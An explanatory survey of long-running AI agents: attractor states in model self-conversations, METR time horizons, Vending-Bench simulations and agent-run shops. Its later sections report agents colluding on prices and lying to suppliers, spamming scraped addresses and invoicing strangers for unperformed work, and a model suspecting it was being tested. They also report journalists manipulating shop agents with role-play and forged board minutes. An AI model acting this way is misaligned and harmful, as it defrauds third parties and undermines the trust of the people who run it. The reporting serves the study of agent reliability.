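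The same model therefore converged or wandered depending on its instruction. But testing one starting sentence isn't enough to show that the region is an attractor, because other starting sentences would have to end up there too. Neither loop oscillated, so that regime was defined but not observed.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had several models paraphrase varied human-written texts 15 times in a row. The wording settled into a two-step cycle, in which each paraphrase resembled the one two steps earlier. In Tacheny's notation, *F*(*F*(*a*)) is close to *a*, but *F*(*a*) is not. Alternating between prompts or between models barely disturbed the cycle. This result is probably compatible with Tacheny's, despite the apparent conflict, because the paraphrasing study counted changes in the text's characters, while Tacheny measured meaning. When a loop alternates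 between two wordings of the same idea, the characters cycle while the meaning stays fixed.

### Debates between models

Two models in conversation also form a loop, since each reply becomes the other model's input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model arguing for a position and the other against it. Each debate paired either two copies of the same model or two different models.

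Ko and Geiping embedded every reply and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that the subject of a debate would not dominate the comparison. Debates between copies of the same model started in much the same region of the embedding space for every model, then drifted toward a different area for each one. Selected debates ended in similar areas when the researchers repeated them with three random seeds. The models also separated when neither side had a position to defend.

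The paper's score for how well these areas are separated is weaker evidence. The score is the average squared distance between two models' end points, divided by the spread of one model's own end points, and the paper counts any result above 1 as separation. But that average equals the sum of the two models' spreads plus the squared distance between their centers, so the score is above 1 even if the two areas overlap completely. Two identical sets of end points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less.

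The text of the debates is more convincing. An AI judge rated each reply for several traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative.

When different models met, each usually moved part of the way toward its partner's area. Suppose a model ends at point *u* when it debates its own copy, its partner ends at *v* when it does the same, and the model ends at *m* when the two meet. The pull on the model is

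α = (*m* − *u*)·(*v* − *u*) / |*v* − *u*|²

which is 0 if the model gets no closer to its partner's area and 1 if it moves the whole distance in that direction. The pull averaged 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, the most easily moved model, and 0.27 for Claude Haiku, the least. Haiku moved every partner it met more than the partner moved it, and its partners began to comment more on the conversation. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

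Grok's replies came to resemble its opponents' in style, but its stance stayed extreme. The models also moved at least as far in directions unrelated to their partner's area as they did toward it. An operator who combines several models in one system can't assume that their habits will average out.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known attractor was reported a year earlier, in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model. The system card describes conversations between two copies of the model that began with open prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence in 90 to 100% of these conversations. They then thanked each other effusively, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank replies.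 Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

The model also reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety evaluations, where it had a specific task or role. One such exchange began with plans for hidden servers and untraceable payments and ended in Zen-like verse.

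Later Claude models behave differently when talking to themselves. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. The bliss pattern appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies ended up discussing, coherently but in circles, why they could not end the conversation.

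Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, nevertheless found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a bliss state in conversations of 60 messages. Three models from other companies also did (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B). Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

The disagreement about Sonnet 4.5 may stem from different definitions of bliss. Anthropic describes the pattern as long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had an AI judge sort stretches of conversation into six phases and counted the last two as bliss, which cover meditative talk and replies reduced to symbols. A quiet exchange of single emoji could count under their definition but not under Anthropic's. In their prompt, they also invited the models to explore any direction "that calls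 to you", which may have encouraged a spiritual tone.

They also placed finished conversations in the context before harmful requests, and most of the models then gave safe answers more often, especially when the conversation had reached bliss. There is little reason yet to credit the spiritual content for this, because the conversations that reached bliss came largely from different models than those that did not, and a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed against DeepSeek.

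The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes conversations between copies of the same model. In 30-turn conversations, copies of GPT-5.2 started designing frameworks and policies and kept refining them. One GPT-5.2 conversation began with rock climbing and ended with the two copies sending each other the same sentence about how gyms grade their routes. Copies of Grok drifted into mystical technical jargon.

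### Why the conversations drift

The leading explanation is that repetition amplifies small biases. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to passing a picture through an image model repeatedly, which tends to produce a caricature. Claude's replies may be only slightly biased toward warmth and reflection, but when two copies talk, each picks up the other's bias and adds its own.

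A simple model shows how this could produce an attractor. Let *x* be the strength of some trait in the conversation. Each reply keeps a share *g* of the existing level and adds a small push *b*:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *gx*ₜ + *b*

If *g* is between 0 and 1, *x* settles at *b*/(1 − *g*) whatever its starting value. With a push of 1, *x* settles at 2 if each reply keeps half of the existing level, and at 20 if each keeps 95%. A person who changes the subject brings *x* back down, but a copy of the same model has the same bias and rarely changes the subject. Self-conditioning is similar, but it involves errors instead of style.

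This explanation fits the differences between models, since a different bias would lead to a different end state. It also implies that training can change the end state. The Alignment Forum post tested this on OLMo, an open model, using versions saved during training. Late in the stage where the model learned to imitate example answers, all five test conversations got stuck in exact repetition. Training on preferences between answers then restored variety. Well into reinforcement learning, four of five conversations ended in short meditative phrases.

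The later stages of training changed the theme of the end states a lot, which suggests that these states are not only a return to the repetitive text a model produces before it is trained as an assistant. This evidence is limited, since it comes from only five conversations per version. It also doesn't explain why training pushed Claude toward spirituality and GPT-5.2 toward policy frameworks.

Some of the strange behavior comes from the harness, which requires another reply even after the conversation has finished. When Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end the conversation whenever they chose, they ended it after about seven turns, typically after discussing philosophy and expressing thanks but before the spiritual talk. The circular endings of Mythos Preview's conversations also look like a response to having no way to stop.

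Instructions only partly change how models behave in these loops. The Alignment Forum post describes a conversation between copies of GPT-5.2 that were given nine rules against the model's usual habits. One rule prohibited designing systems, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure. Adding climbing as a set topic kept them on the subject, but they analyzed falls from the wall the way engineers trace a fault.

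### Agents with tools but no instructions

These experiments may reveal little about agents that do real work. In a working agent's loop, the next input also includes a tool result *o*ₜ, so each step becomes *a*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ). A failing test can break the model out of a repetitive pattern, and a passing one can end the loop. Models can still drift when they have a task, as the bliss state did appear in 13% of Anthropic's evaluations, but an evaluator's replies probably correct drift less effectively than an error message does.

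The outside input also has to carry information. When Anthropic's testers repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only "hi", the model spent about seven turns commenting on the pattern. It then made up serial stories and other entertainments for 50 to 100 turns, and its replies eventually shrank to an emoji or two.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models as agents in conditions closer to an office. The agents had file tools and folders of realistic public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing plans. The folders contained problems they could work on, including gaps in the data and reviews awaiting a decision. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, the prompt set no task. The agents read the records in 97% of these runs, but in 80% they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. Across the whole experiment, 27% of turns went to rereading files and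 only 6% to philosophical or similar reflection. This supports the objection, since agents with something to read mostly read it instead of reflecting on their own nature.

In another 600 runs, the agents had the files and a hint, "see what needs doing", but most models did about as little as before. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which worked on at least one of the problems in 87% of its runs but wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. Most of the other models were small or old, so current leading models may not be as idle. When the prompt explicitly asked for a summary of the files, 86% of runs produced something, but the agent read the records in only half of them.

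*Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps in an unfamiliar environment with no task. Open models discovered little, and poor exploration could make a second agent worse at later tasks than it would have been without any exploration.

*OpenLife* (2026) followed six long-running agents that could chat on Discord and also act on their own. They mostly reacted to messages and seldom started anything, likely in part because their software's default instructions told them that they had no independent goals and tended to stay silent when idle. In chat, the agents' writing converged on a common style, but in self-directed work each kept to its own concerns. This suggests that conversation causes much of the convergence seen in the experiments without tools.

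Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent that had to set its own goals. The agent, which ran on the small model Qwen3-4B, invented a task, carried it out with file tools and code, saved a summary and invented another. It solved its tasks well, but most were stock programming exercises that are common in training data, such as a calculator, a password generator and several programs that check for square numbers. If the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, it would set itself the same one in the next run. When the instructions encouraged it to explore, it often got stuck rereading the same files.

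The repeated tasks have a simpler cause than an attractor, and better records reduced them, though Nachkov and colleagues give no counts. The agent's tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store each task with its actions and the outcome. Users could also steer the agent toward newer ideas, but the effect soon wore off because the agent did not save their feedback.

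## Tests of how long a model can work alone

It is hard to judge how long an agent can work alone unless it has a task it can fail. Two organizations have built tests that give models tasks and score the results. METR uses more than two hundred separate tasks of very different lengths to find the length at which models begin to fail. Andon Labs, a company that studies agents in business, has a model run one vending machine through a simulated year.

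### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To find out how long a task is, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

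The model then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Software scores the attempts, and people review suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)ᵇ)

*P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. *T* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

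METR also estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter than the 50% length. Its first estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points give a *b* of about 0.8. The curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a time horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, but that is a guess based on the 50% and 80% trends.

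### From one hour to 27

The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, a METR researcher.

| Model | Time horizon at 50% | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
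| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet held the record in March 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out less than a year later. By then few of the test's tasks were still hard, which is why the last interval is so wide. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It has since built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the new tasks with checkable answers.

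An increase from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the reported trend. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and a line fitted through many models may not pass through either. The starting date affects the estimate more. In METR's January 2026 data, the doubling time was about seven months counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

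The time horizons estimated for individual models are less reliable than the trend. GPT-5's estimate rose 55% in January 2026, mostly because METR had changed the mix of tasks. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the human times for the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times in the November set are also estimates.

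In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human task times as uncertain. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

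*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably explains some of the rapid early growth in time horizons.

### What 27 hours does not mean

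A 27-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, not to how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and an agent can also run for a week and produce nothing. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

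The people in METR's trials are also new to each task, so an employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in much less than two hours.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that the model completes with varying reliability. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With a perfect checker and enough retries, a loop running GPT-5 might therefore finish about two-thirds of such tasks, but it would probably use up its budget on the remaining third without completing them.

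*Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate is transformative if a person picks out the good results, but disastrous if all the output goes directly to customers. Without a person checking, errors also compound when a job consists of several such tasks.

Almost all of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the revised title of its original paper reflects this: *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In follow-up work, METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

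METR's November update added a few tasks in which success depends on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year earlier, METR had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar", but this time it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend.

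### A simulated year in business

METR's tasks end when the agent submits an answer. In a business, an agent's earlier decisions affect its later results, and forgetting an order in March can leave the shelves empty in April. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, tests how a model handles these delayed effects by having it run a vending machine business for one simulated year, starting with $500.

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, keeps goods in storage, restocks a vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* says the agent pays $2 a day to operate and goes bankrupt after missing ten daily payments. Payments are irreversible. The instructions tell the agent to maximize profit and to act on its own, without waiting for a user. The score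 is the money in the bank at the end of the year, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says is averaged over five runs.

A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, in which the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. Its context window holds 69,000 tokens, about a thousandth of that, and the harness drops older messages automatically, so the agent has to keep anything it will need months later in its notes or reminders. The simulation charges $100 per million output tokens. If that covers everything the model writes, output costs $6,000 to $10,000 a year, about as much money as many models have left at the end.

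The first version of the test, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs described in their 2025 paper *Vending-Bench*, became known for the agents' failures, which occurred in some runs of even the best models. Typically, the agent first made a small mistake about the state of the business, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it had not, or forgetting an order. It then based later decisions on the mistake and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the daily $2, and the agent reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.

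Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent failed and when its context window filled, which suggests that limited memory was not the cause. This fits the experiments on self-conditioning, since a larger window would have kept the false belief about the order in the agent's context for longer.

Trading is harder in the second version. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one product and deliver another. Deliveries run late, suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. Models still make thousands of dollars. The table combines the Andon Labs leaderboard from late September 2026 with the results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

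| Model | Average final balance, alone | Average final balance, competing in September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | |

Each model had only five or six runs, so the order in the middle of the leaderboard means little. Opus 4.7 trails Opus 5 by $245, for example, but the leaderboard gives Opus 5's balance a margin of error of about $2,100 either way. The gap between the two GPT-6 models and the rest is more convincing. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, so even GPT-6 Astra ends with only about a quarter of that. The leading models now lose most of the possible profit through ordinary business decisions, and staying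 coherent for a year no longer seems to be their main obstacle.

### Price agreements and other misconduct

Andon Labs also has a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models run machines at the same location. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed in it for a simulated year on a busy San Francisco street. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they were competitors, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

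An invented example shows why such agreements are unstable. Suppose two machines sell 100 cans a day between them, and each can costs its seller $1. If both charge $3, each sells 50 cans and makes $100. If one cuts its price to $2.80 and takes 30 sales from the other, it makes $144 and its rival makes $40. If the rival then matches the lower price, each sells 50 cans again and makes $90. The seller that proposes the price floor and is first to secretly break it makes the most, at least until the other notices. GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct fits this pattern, which is familiar in economics.

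Vending Times reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure exactly matches Opus 5's score on the leaderboard for models running alone, so it is probably not what Opus 5 earned in the competition. It is therefore weak evidence about whether keeping to the agreement earned more than breaking it.

In the September results, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 earned about a quarter less than they had alone, and Opus 5.5 earned about an eighth less. None of the three colluded, but all deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not telling suppliers when they had shipped an order twice.

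The models were told to make as much money as possible and were scored on nothing else, so this behavior should not be read as their natural business ethics. A lie that gets a discount raises the balance, and it carries no penalty unless a supplier in the simulation reacts badly. A human manager told to maximize profit would normally understand that fraud and price-fixing were still off limits. A price floor agreed between rival shops, for example, is illegal in the United States. The agents often did not act as if such limits applied, which matters because real operators also write short, bare instructions.

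However, the instruction alone doesn't determine how a model behaves. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence, while the three models tested in September formed none. Misconduct doesn't reliably earn a model more money, either. Fable 5 did poorly, and Opus 5.5 ended with less than Opus 5 even though it invented price histories. A natural next experiment would add one line to the instruction forbidding deception and agreements with competitors, run the same models again, and compare their conduct and balances.

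### When the model suspects a test

Perhaps a model lies to suppliers because it has worked out that they don't exist. If so, its behavior in the simulation could be a poor guide to how it would treat real suppliers.

Runs of Claude Fable 5.2 gave this objection some support in November 2026. The Chinese article *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) relays Andon Labs' account of the runs, in which the model recognized the test. It recalled from the paper about the test that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It also suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and took customers' complaints for exam questions. Some of these suspicions were correct, since the simulation's designers had included dishonest and failing suppliers.

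The knowledge did not help Fable 5.2, which finished 12th although it was among the strongest models available. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. A low balance can therefore reflect caution about being tested as well as a lack of business skill, and the two can't be told apart from the score.

A model that suspects it is in a test might behave better than it would in a real shop because it expects to be graded, or it might lie more freely because it believes the suppliers are fictional and nobody will be hurt. Comparing runs in which a model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't would be a start, though a model can suspect something without writing it down. A model that has learned to expect staged bankruptcies and fake customers may also treat a real customer's complaint as staged and fail to give a refund.

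### From a score to a real job

Tests like these let an operator compare models under identical conditions, and they can expose a type of failure before an agent handles real money. Predicting the success rate on a particular job is much harder. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their employees give to agents. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as the actual horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. According to Faisal's account of these figures, the actual horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

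The comparison somewhat exaggerates METR's error. Naam estimated the models' horizons from a general index of capability instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. Employees also give models some jobs that are badly specified or impossible, while METR removes such jobs from its set. But an operator's jobs aren't filtered either, and OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) had six models do real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began in December 2026, has agents start companies with real money, and the early companies it displays have lost between $18 and $503 each.

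Simulations also provide little evidence about rare disasters because they involve so few runs. If an agent ruins one business in ten, five runs will all go well 59% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, an operator would need about 300 independent runs without a failure, all on work like the intended job. That many runs would be affordable for a ten-minute task with an automatic check, but expensive for a simulated year of several thousand messages. For a real shop, they would take centuries of trading.

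## Trials in which agents ran real businesses

Since 2025, Anthropic, Andon Labs and others have given agents small budgets and let them trade with office staff or the public. Most of these agents lost money, and people did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Researchers can't repeat such trials hundreds of times to measure how often agents fail, but the trials do expose agents to customers who haggle, joke and lie, and who can cost the business real money.

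### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It could search the web and keep notes, but its email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without the agent knowing, also played the wholesaler.

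The shop lost money, often through mistakes that a new employee would not make. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that had the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The largest loss came from tungsten cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke. The agent quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold the cubes for less than it had paid.

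Customers also talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, the agent reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. After a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also said it had signed its contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then noticed that it was April Fools' Day and recorded in its notes an invented meeting in which security staff said the episode was a joke. After that, it returned to normal.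 Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or why it ended.

Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too quick to agree to requests. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) similarly found that the company's own agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit even though staff often stepped in.

### What changed in the second phase

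Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful shop. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. The agent got software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for checking suppliers' prices, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before placing an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

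Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was simply requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the better models, because the tools and instructions also changed, and the customers, who were staff, had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

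Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic introduced a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credit. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, so the second was a poor check on the first. On some nights they drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". Although they had a business to run, these exchanges resembled the bliss state that copies of Claude reached in conversations without a task.

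The agents also overlooked laws that applied to their decisions. An engineer proposed a contract that would fix the January price of a large quantity of onions. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

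People still did a lot of the work. They stocked the shelves and helped the agents out of trouble with customers, and the agent had no means of paying for goods, so that it would have to check with a person before every purchase. Later descriptions of the project are therefore somewhat misleading. Fortune (2026) describes its premise as a business run with "no human input" and quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who said of the machine in June 2026, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." That may be true of buying and pricing snacks for friendly customers, but Petersson's company sells the idea, and the remark came without financial accounts to support it.

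### A newsroom tries to break the shop

In November 2025, Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom test both versions of the agent on a machine of its own. The newspaper's columnist Joanna Stern, whose article To Vima republished, received the goods, stocked the machine and logged its contents. The machine had no locks or sensors, so payment depended on the honor system.

The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused the agent of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation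 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

The second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had an agent named Seymour Cash as its manager, refused price cuts for a time. A reporter then produced a forged document about the company's purpose and false board minutes that suspended the manager's powers and stopped all sales for profit. After some discussion, both agents accepted the documents and made everything free again.

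Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have stopped pursuing its goals because its context window filled up. That could explain the first collapse, after 140 messages of pressure, better than the second. The forged minutes worked because the agents had no reliable way to check who was in charge. Anthropic's staff had exploited the same weakness in their own office by convincing Claudius that an employee named Mihir had won an election for chief executive. An ordinary program that accepted price changes only from named accounts would probably have fixed this, but a larger context window would not have.

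Both trials invited people to attack the agent. Normal customers would have less time and less reason to do so, but a few would still try if the shop were on the open internet, and one successful attack can cost more than the shop earns from weeks of snack sales.

### A shop and a café with employees

Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses in April 2026 with Andon Market, a boutique on Union Street in San Francisco. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, an agent named Luna had authority over the shop's stock, prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, and chose its two workers. Luna had already spent about $13,000 in the month the shop opened.

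*On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice, lists other things the agent could use, including a bank account, email, a phone system, the shop's website and staff schedules. The agent could not stock shelves or open accounts on some websites. Complaints in the post include suppliers who stopped replying and tools that did not work, which a simulation can easily leave out.

Forgetting a rule does more harm when an agent employs people. In August, Luna decided to dismiss a worker after losing track of a policy it had written. The written policy did not help because nothing showed it to the model again when it was needed. The people who carried out the decision could have caught the mistake, but only if they knew about the policy and thought it was their job to object.

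The café in Stockholm had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how the café's agent, Mona, analyzed the lease as soon as it arrived, negotiated with suppliers, hired staff and managed purchasing. By September, however, both the café and the San Francisco shop were losing money, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs announcement. The company blamed high rents and the wages of human staff. It said that the agents improved with each new model and that it expected both businesses to become profitable.

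A café can have good early sales and still lose money. Suppose it pays $20,000 a month in rent and wages, and keeps half of its sales after paying for ingredients. It needs monthly sales of $40,000 to break even, so at $30,000 it may look busy while losing $5,000 a month. Many cafés with human managers fail for the same reason. Whether Mona is a bad manager depends on what a person would have earned in the same premises and whether a good manager would have signed that lease. Vending machines avoid most of the rent and wages, which may be why they became profitable first. According to Andon Labs, the best models could run one at a profit by the end of 2025.

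### Agents with few rules

The research company Bottleneck Labs gave agents an open-ended instruction and almost unlimited use of a computer. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent received $350, a Mac with administrator rights and an existing iPhone app with 61 users, and had 24 hours to grow the business "as much as possible". It made several sound changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. After 1,129 tool calls, the app had five more users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447. The agent's cash fell by only $99.50, and the rest was probably the cost of running the model.

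Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the test in September with seven models. Each got $300, its own computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from a public forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent email until its providers blocked it, then invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices at once. Most of the agents chose to spend most of their time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

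The agents spent about $360 on real transactions and used about $2,800 worth of computing. Computing can be a large running cost even for a business with no staff, and most published results from such trials leave it out.

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

The largest comparison so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents had to come up with the business ideas, build the websites and find customers themselves. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to accept payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start sub-agents.

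The rules were stricter than in the Bottleneck trials. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Faisal writes that the trial allowed no human help, but Astra filed 21 requests for it, and Neon completed tasks that the other two models passed to a person, so people may have carried out a few of the steps.

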